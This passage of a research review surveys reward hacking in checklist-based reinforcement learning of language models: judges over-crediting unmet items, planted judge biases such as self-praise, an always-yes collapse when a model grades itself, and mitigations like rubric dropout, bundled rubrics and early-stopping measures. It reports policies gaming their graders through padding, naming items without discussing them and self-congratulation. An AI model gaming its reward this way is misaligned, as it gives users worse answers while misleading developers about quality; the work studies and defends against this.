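| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every judge wrongly passed more items than it wrongly failed, which is the more dangerous direction.

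The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge was about as good as the panel on this test, so when the two disagree, the panel may well be wrong.

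### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the team graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. They looked only at newly credited items, which the training judge passes now but failed at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three reference judges rejected it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that are wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

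Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, $N_i$ is 1 if the item is newly credited, and $J_i$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over all the items for all the test prompts. Suppose there are only four:

| Item | Weight | Training judge, before | Training judge, now | Panel members who pass it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| B | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| C | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
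| D | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Items A, B and C are newly credited, with a total weight of 10. Only B, which has a weight of 3, counts as wrong, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. C doesn't count as wrong because one panel member accepts it. D is also an undeserved pass, but it isn't newly credited, so it doesn't enter the calculation.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the new points late in training were ones that no panel member would have given. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the team repeated the medical run with the weak judge and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

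Mahmoud and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because they count a credit as wrong only if it is rejected unanimously. This is true only if the unanimous rejections are correct, and the comparison with experts suggests that some aren't. Chance also contributes to the starting level, because the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint and an item can go from "no" to "yes" without the policy having learned anything. Gaming doesn't explain all of the rise either, because once a policy satisfies the items it can, the judge's mistakes make up more of what is left to gain.

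HealthBench gives better evidence that the weak judge did harm, because neither its items nor its grader, GPT-4.1, was used in training. The untrained policy scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The policy trained with the weak judge still ended well above the untrained one, but it got worse over the last 250 steps while its measured reward kept rising.

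### Three ways to pass an unmet item

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the item and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The table illustrates the three main types with an invented prompt, "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", and the answer "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, then dab it with cold water and a mild cleaner."

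| Type of failure | Share of cases | Item that the judge wrongly passes | What the answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound item | 36.0% | Says to blot the stain and to test the cleaner on a hidden spot | Any mention of a test |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | Explains that hot water can damage wool | Any mention of hot water |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Recommends a cleaner labelled as safe for wool | Any mention of wool-safe products |

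In the most common subtype (32.9% of all cases), the item had two required parts and the answer met only one. The judge's instructions already said to pass an item only if the answer met every part, so repeating the rule more firmly is unlikely to help much. Splitting such an item into two items with one requirement each is more promising.

When an answer only implies a point, the checklist writer has to decide whether the user needs it stated. If the user only needs to know to use cold water, the item should check only for that instruction, and the judge's "yes" is correct. If the user also needs the reason, the item should require a sentence that gives it. Some of the panel's rejections may be pedantic, because an answer can be useful without stating the reason an item requires.

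If the judge matches answers to a checklist item too loosely, the item needs more exact wording, such as a note that "a mild cleaner" doesn't count. In 21.1% of all cases, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic.

These are inferences from the failures, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rewritten items. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the items before training begins.

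The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many items as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The team concludes that the failures come from item-by-item grading in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. However, GPT-5.4 described all the failures, so some of the similarity may come from how it describes them.

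*MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a more blatant failure, called vacuous credit, in which the judge gives a high score on an item for empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications, although the required content is missing. In the carpet example, "Always take care to protect delicate fibres" might earn the point about hot water.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to say which of a judge's many biases the policy has found, or when it found it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

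$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's normal score for the answer, $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If the feature is self-praise, an answer with a clean score of 0.6 that congratulates itself gets 1.1 and beats a modest answer with a clean score of 0.9. The policy sees only the total, while the researchers can follow the two parts separately. The clean judge has biases too, so its score is a reference point and not the true quality.

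The team trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. In each run they planted a preference for one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the total score had diverged from the clean score and that feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

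Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy never learned to use the blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, probably because it almost never produced them there. GRPO can't reinforce a feature that doesn't appear in the sampled answers.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
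| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that during the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the feature was more common in answers with a clean score over 0.5 than in the others. On both datasets, the policy found a bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher, probably because training on good answers also reinforces their other features. The three runs on each dataset would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and both sets would do so one time in 36, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

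After finding a bias, the policy seems to have exploited it faster the more easily it could produce the feature. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words 100% of the time, the blessings 98.7%, the self-praise 95% and the format only 66%. The format was also the only feature that didn't spread quickly once hacking had begun. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

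Self-praise appeared late but did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained policy scored 31.7, the policy trained with the clean judge 33.3 and the policy trained with the self-praise bias 23.7. On HealthBench the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the one trained with the clean judge 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to the self-praising style. An outside benchmark can therefore fail to detect reward hacking if its judge has the same bias.

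### When the policy judges itself

The judges discussed so far had fixed weights, so the policy could only find judging mistakes that already existed. When one model both writes and judges, training can create new ones. Dash and colleagues tested this setup with the policy and checklists from their other experiments, and the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps. They call the failure always-yes collapse because the model comes to answer "yes" to almost every item about almost every answer.

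They give two causes. One is that when the model judges, it is most likely to overlook the mistakes it makes most readily when writing. The other is that the same model writes and judges, so every update to the writer also changes the judge. Suppose an answer meets two of five items. The reward can rise from 0.4 to 1 because the model learns to meet the other three, or because it learns to mark them "yes" when they are not met. Nothing in the training favours the first. Once every verdict is "yes", all answers get the same reward and learning stops.

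The second cause appears to account for most of the damage. The untrained policy misses the same errors, but using it as a fixed judge left the IFEval score almost unchanged.

Dash and colleagues combined three measures against the collapse:

- The model judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy and shows how sure the verdict is.
- The model also trains as a judge. Some of its examples have known correct verdicts. Others come from its own recent answers, where the label is "met" if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and "not met" if at most 37.5% were. With eight votes, that means six or more and three or fewer. Items in between get no label.
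- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on answers that haven't passed every item. It applies only to items with at least one "yes", since those are the verdicts that could drift upwards.

| Self-judging set-up, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 73.89 |
| Known verdicts, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.77 |
| Known verdicts, 3 votes, weak penalty | 75.56 |
| The same, plus the model's own recent answers | 76.27 |
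| The same, with 8 votes | 77.02 |

A penalty that is too strong apparently also suppresses correct "yes" verdicts. The best version gained 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 points after 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge. These runs were also much shorter than the 400 steps over which the unprotected model collapsed, so they don't show whether the protection lasts. The method doesn't use a second model during training, but it still needs some correct verdicts from outside.

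### Stronger judges and narrower tasks for them

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, and the runs with GPT-OSS-120B show how much it can help. Developers keep using weaker judges because they are cheaper. The judge grades every answer at every step, so the difference in price adds up quickly.

Grading the items one at a time may not help much. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges grade the whole list in one call, but when they tried separate calls on the expert-labelled medical answers, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

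Another approach leaves less to the judge's discretion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does this for questions about images. If an item has a checkable answer, such as a time on a clock, a language model only extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. It doesn't see the image either, because it might then work out the answer itself and give the policy credit for it. A judge grades the remaining items, also without seeing the image.

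The team tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary answers and on bad answers written to fool it, including 250 that never commit to a final answer and 250 adversarial ones. The last two columns show how often the grader gave undeserved credit. All figures are percentages.

| Grading set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
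| Without the checking programs | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |

The four set-ups are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, and the full method isn't the best of them. The differences appear only on answers written to exploit the grader, and a policy's answers may come to resemble these after enough training. A developer who chooses a judge by its agreement with experts on ordinary answers could easily miss these differences. Even the full method gave undeserved credit to adversarial answers 18% of the time.

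### Knowing when to stop

If over-crediting grows during training, a developer can stop before it does much harm. The training reward doesn't help in deciding when to stop, because it peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run by Mahmoud and colleagues. Having the panel grade every checkpoint works, but it takes three expensive verdicts per item.

The team therefore devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the checklist in front of it. For each of 300 test prompts, the policy sees the checklist and writes ten answers. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the checklist and without it:

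$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer has $\ell_{\text{with}} = -0.5$ and $\ell_{\text{without}} = -0.8$, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less likely without the checklist. On average the gap can't be above zero, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the checklist. As the gap closes, the policy's answers without the checklist become more like its answers with it.

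The policy's score when it can see the checklist is a good target because it is high. With the list, the untrained policy scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, by the panel's verdicts. Without it, the policies trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 and 0.36. The scores with the list also held steady during training, so a narrowing gap between the two scores means that the answers written without the list are improving.

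In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but with the weak judge it stopped closing or widened again midway through. The gap was always at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Longer answers don't explain this, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled.

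However, stopping at the right time saves only a little. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while choosing it by the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. On HealthBench, the weak-judge policy would have scored 0.293 with a perfectly timed stop, well below the 0.316 that the strong-judge policy scored at the end. The gap also inherits any fault in the checklist, so it can't be used to detect hacking that occurs even when the judge is correct.

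Wang and colleagues tried to find the start of hacking from the training logs alone. They built an AI agent that compares early and late answers, looks for a pattern that has become common, and narrows down when it began to spread. The agent is given the prompts, answers, checklists and total rewards, but not the planted bonus. Over the six CHERRL runs with hacking, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the slowly spreading format. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps. Monitors that checked each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when given the rewards. Since all six runs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

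### Rubric Dropout

Early stopping accepts that the reward will go bad. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make it harder to exploit in the first place. At every training step, they leave out a random part of each checklist, always keeping at least three items:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the reward includes item $k$ in this step and 0 otherwise. The judge grades the whole list in one call, so the method needs no extra compute. All answers in a GRPO group share the same random selection of items. Otherwise one answer might be scored on the easy items and another on the hard ones, and the difference between their rewards would be a poor measure of their relative quality.

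On average, dropout doesn't change which answers do better. If the method drops each item with probability $f$, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks to $1-f$ of its size before GRPO rescales the rewards, and the rescaling restores it. What dropout adds is noise, with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on item $k$ and the group's average verdict. Suppose answer A is 0.5 above the average on one item of weight 4, and answer B is 0.5 above it on four items of weight 1. Both lead by 2 points. When the method drops half the items, both lead by 1 point on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and only 0.5 for B. A trick that works on a single item therefore gets a much less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim that it is the mechanism.

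In one experiment, Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested every 20 steps on prompts and items from other benchmarks. The reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. Without dropout, the 8B model's reference score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the reference score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

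The next table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, when this decline was under way.

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

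Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. It hardly changed the peak scores or the training reward, so it helped by slowing the decline. The 8B policy gained most on items that call for substance. At step 600, for example, it passed 55.9% of the ResearchQA items about comparisons with 50% dropout and 41.9% without. The policy without dropout had meanwhile drifted towards a template of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all its late answers on science reached the length limit.

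The noise from dropout could also have delayed the hacking without preventing it. To check, the team compared policies at the same level of over-crediting instead of at the same step. When the training judge was over-crediting 40% of the medical items, the 8B policy's reference score was 31.3% with 50% dropout and 28.5% without. When it was over-crediting 35% of the science items, the scores were 52.5% with dropout and 50.8% without. Dropout therefore seems to do more than delay the hacking, although the difference in science is small.

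The medical gains are less certain because almost every figure comes from a single run. The team repeated only one setting, the 4B policy with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2% in one medical run and 23.1% in the other. The table shows the better run. Without dropout, the 4B policy scored 23.2%. Differences between dropout rates may also be mostly noise. In medicine, the 8B policy scored between 28.5% and 30.1% at rates from 20% to 50%, in no clear order, and fell to 27.7% at 60%, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered enough of what matters.

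### Dropping near-duplicates together

Long checklists often contain redundant items, which weakens dropout. If three items ask for the same thing and the method drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear only $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same behaviour. On a small sample of science answers, dropping half of the items removed only about 20% of the variation in reward.

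Block dropout groups items with similar wording beforehand and drops or keeps each group as a whole, so the repeated requirement disappears half of the time. At the same 50% rate, it raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the three sizes and two fields and reduced over-crediting by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The largest gain, 2.8 points, is again for the 4B policy in medicine, but it is measured against the worse of the two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces the gain to about 0.9 points.

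Grouping items by similar wording can also miss duplicates. In one of the paper's examples, a checklist about an elbow injury in small children has two items on the age at which the injury is most common, but the grouping puts them in different blocks.

### Dropout compared with POW3R

POW3R gives more weight to items that separate the current answers, which concentrates the reward on those items, while dropout spreads it out. Yang and colleagues, who include POW3R's lead author, tested both methods on the medical task with the 8B policy. Late in training, the average reference score was 27.0% with POW3R, 28.2% with fixed weights and 30.1% with 50% dropout. The training judge over-credited 42.2% of the items with POW3R, 40.4% with fixed weights and 37.2% with 50% dropout.

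A possible reason is that an item separates the answers well while the policy is learning to game it, because some answers already use the trick and others don't. POW3R would then give the item more weight just as the policy is learning to exploit it. But the comparison used a simplified version of POW3R that lacked two safeguards. The items had no categories to balance, and the weights followed each new group of answers at once instead of adjusting gradually. The comparison also had only one run per method.

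Dropout leaves most of the problem in place. On science, the 8B policy lost 16.4 to 18.0 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. At the 50% dropout rate, the judge was still over-crediting 29.5% of the science items and 37.2% of the medical ones late in training. Removing items can make a trick unreliable if it works on only a few of them, but if the judge accepts vague or partial content on every item, that content will earn reward whichever items remain.

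## Gaming the list: satisfying every question and answering worse

A more accurate judge removes unearned points, but it can't penalize faults that no checklist item covers. So even if every verdict is correct, a policy can raise its reward while its answers get worse.

One example is the overviews that RLCF's policy sometimes wrote in early runs. They could score well on a checklist in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, written for a prompt about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. A response earns points for explaining the effect (weight 100), flowing logically (90), covering several effects (80), avoiding irrelevant material (75) and being concise (75). An overview that names several effects but explains none could earn 320 of the 420 points, or 76%.

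To discourage this, the developers added a universal item with a weight of 100 to every list. If the outline fails this item, it still earns 320 points out of 520, or 62%, so the item reduces the reward for the trick but doesn't eliminate it. The main experiments include no run without the universal item, so its contribution to RLCF's results is unknown.

### Judges with and without the list

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the problem in the medical run that used their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, where over-crediting was low. They had the reference panel compare answers from the trained and untrained policies. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the checklists, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it graded without them. The same three models made both comparisons, so the reversal can't come from differences in the judges' ability.

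Without the checklists, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges agreed on the direction of the changes in correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

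These judges had no checklist, but their prompt told them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This favours the untrained policy, whose answers averaged about 2,100 characters, compared with 5,800 after training. These instructions may have made the judges' preference for the untrained policy look stronger than it would under a neutral prompt. They don't explain all of it, because a separate count of factual claims also found more false ones as training went on.

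Training with a more accurate judge led to smaller declines in quality. On one panel member's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even with the strong judge, the trained science policy won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one.

### Presence items and absence items

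Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the lists themselves encourage this. They had a language model sort 12,956 items from 500 medical prompts. Presence items, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence items, which reward it for avoiding a fault, carried 8.6%. The first three rows of the table are presence items, and all figures are percentages.

| What the item checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after |
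|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as how blood volume changes in pregnancy | 70.6 | 24.1 | 38.5 |
| Safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style, such as clear language | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Freedom from factual errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Constraints, such as not inventing eligibility rules | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

Safety advice improved most, by 35 percentage points, but a policy can achieve that gain by adding the same standard sentence to every answer. Overall, the policy's satisfaction rate rose by 14.9 percentage points on presence items and fell by 2.0 points on absence items.

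The imbalance arises because an item writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. The exact split also depends partly on wording. The classifier counted "uses clear, jargon-free language" as a presence item, but it could just as well be counted as an item about avoiding jargon.

The team compared answers to the same prompt from different points in training. Answers that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Absence items showed no relationship with length. The share of claims that were false didn't rise with presence items (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

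This evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges. They didn't train a second policy on lists with more absence items, and the HealthBench results don't make up for that. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench, where absence items carry 22.5% of the weight, and the team finds this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced lists. But the balance of those lists can't explain why the ratings fell less, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's items and the judges who rated quality never saw them.

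### Paying for a missed decision with easy points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the same reversal to the weighted sum, which lets an answer miss the most important item and make up the points with easy ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical checklists from RubricHub, a collection Mahmoud's team also used. They then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the detailed items written for each prompt, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on a small set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

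Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was to avoid a referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. In repeat runs, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300.

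The researchers also tested the reward before training. They edited the policy's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The middle column uses the original items in groups, and all the items in a group must be true at once. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites the items.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Items grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
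|---|---|---|---|
| Name something from the list without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When item scores are summed, an answer gains 7.3 points by naming a listed item and loses almost nothing by dropping its most important advice, so a policy that does both scores higher overall.

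### What a sum rewards, and what a bundle rewards

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy satisfies item $i$. Under the weighted fraction, the expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$, so a small increase in $p_i$ pays

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This rate doesn't depend on how hard the item is or whether the answer satisfies any other item. If an item about drinking water has the same weight as one about calling an ambulance, equal progress on either adds the same reward, so the policy will improve fastest on whichever is easier.

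Now put the items into bundles. A bundle $B_k$ earns the total weight of its items, $W_k$, only if the answer satisfies all of them. If the items are independent, then for an item in that bundle

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in B_k,\, j \ne i} p_j$$

An example list about the baby's fever has four equally weighted items, in two bundles of two. One bundle contains "says whether the baby needs emergency care", which the policy satisfies 20% of the time, and "lists warning signs", which it satisfies 50% of the time. The other bundle covers care at home. The table shows the gain in expected reward from raising the satisfaction rate of one of the first two items by 40 percentage points.

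| Improvement | Sum | Bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs, from 50% to 90% | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Emergency decision, from 20% to 60% | +0.10 | +0.10 |

With bundles, the warning signs add less than half as much reward as the decision because they usually appear in answers that get the decision wrong. Once the policy lists warning signs 90% of the time, the same improvement in the decision raises the reward by 0.18.

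The formula also implies a weakness in bundles. If an answer already fails a bundle, failing another item in it doesn't lower the reward further. This may be why deleting the key recommendation barely lowered any of the three rewards in the editing test. The derivation describes only what the reward favours and doesn't predict what GRPO will find, and the paper makes no stronger claim.

### Ruling out length, the KL penalty and the judge

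Long answers are an obvious possible cause, since the trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. The researchers therefore halved the length limit, and in other runs they changed the item weights or added a KL penalty.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
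| Half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Critical items count three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, although the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained policy's. The stronger KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but it also removed about two thirds of the gain in coverage.

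The check on the judge is weaker because it changed only the model used for evaluation. A second evaluator, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained policies in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the loss doesn't depend on a single evaluator. But every policy learned from the same training judge, Doubao-mini. A related model, Doubao-lite, recorded a coverage gain of 17.7 points where DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 5.5, so over-crediting by the training judge may also have contributed to the collapse.

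Using the checklists only to select answers for imitation avoided the collapse. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its checklist. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score roughly matched ProRubric's. However, the 8B version lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where reinforcement learning with the weighted sum gained about 7.

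### ProRubric

ProRubric turns each checklist into two to five bundles before training. One checklist has 32 items for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. A language model sorts them into four bundles: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). It rewrites each bundle as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition that makes the answer fail the bundle whatever else it contains. For example, an answer fails the emergency bundle if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge then gives one verdict per bundle.

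The next table compares ProRubric with other ways of combining the same items. The "one overall rating" row uses the original list with implicit aggregation, as Gunjal and colleagues did.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Items in bundles, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
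| ProRubric with partial credit within a bundle | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single bundle | 33.5 | 36.9 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost when training with the sum, without reducing coverage, but still ended 17.3 points below the untrained policy. With the 8B model, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

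Strict all-or-nothing bundles don't seem essential, since partial credit and an overall rating did about as well. In all three versions, no item earns points by itself. Merging all the items into one bundle kept the appropriateness score but made learning harder, because in about two thirds of GRPO's groups, every answer received the same reward.

The reward still sums the bundles, so adding material can still raise it. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, and in blind comparisons the two judges disagreed about whether they were better than the untrained policy's. Among pairs with a clear winner, GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained policy's answer in 80% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 33%.

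A mild KL penalty (strength 0.01) helped ProRubric much more than it helped the sum. With ProRubric, the policy scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, keeping nearly half of its gain in coverage and losing only 6 points of appropriateness. With the sum, the same penalty left appropriateness at 27.9.

The bundling happens once per prompt, so it adds no computation when people use the trained model. The researchers didn't measure how it changes the computation needed for judging. It also lowers scores on tasks that call for breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards covering many points, the 4B policy scored 61.1 with ProRubric and 62.9 with the sum.

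### Where the answers did not collapse

The same researchers trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, and compared them using four general criteria, including whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. The table shows the change in that score from the untrained policy. The last two columns show the percentage of pairs with a clear winner in which each judge, without a list, preferred the untrained policy to the one trained with the sum.

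| Domain | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Writing improved under the sum by every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy overall, although its answers had become more repetitive. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely, apparently because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the added completeness than to the extra length and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

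The editing test explains some of this pattern. Naming a listed item without discussing it gained 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lost 0.8 in science. Science items often require a derivation, such as a threshold energy, so a policy can't satisfy them just by mentioning a name. Adding correct but unrequested material raised scores in every domain, from 10.8 points in science to 22.7 in medicine. In writing it gained 18.9 points, yet the trained policy still improved, so a weighted sum can create an incentive to pad without causing a collapse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain why the writing policy improved despite this incentive.

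### Missing items or the wrong sum?

If the problem is an incomplete list, adding the missing item should help even when item scores are summed, whereas if the problem is the sum, bundling the existing items should help without any new ones. ProRubric tried both. It added one item to every list, on whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking.

| Appropriateness | Original list | With the added item |
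|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the item gained 8.2 points under the sum, and ProRubric gained 10.8 without that item. Together they gained 17.1, close to the 19.0 expected if the two effects simply added up. Both explanations therefore seem to hold, and the combined gain recovered about 60% of the loss.

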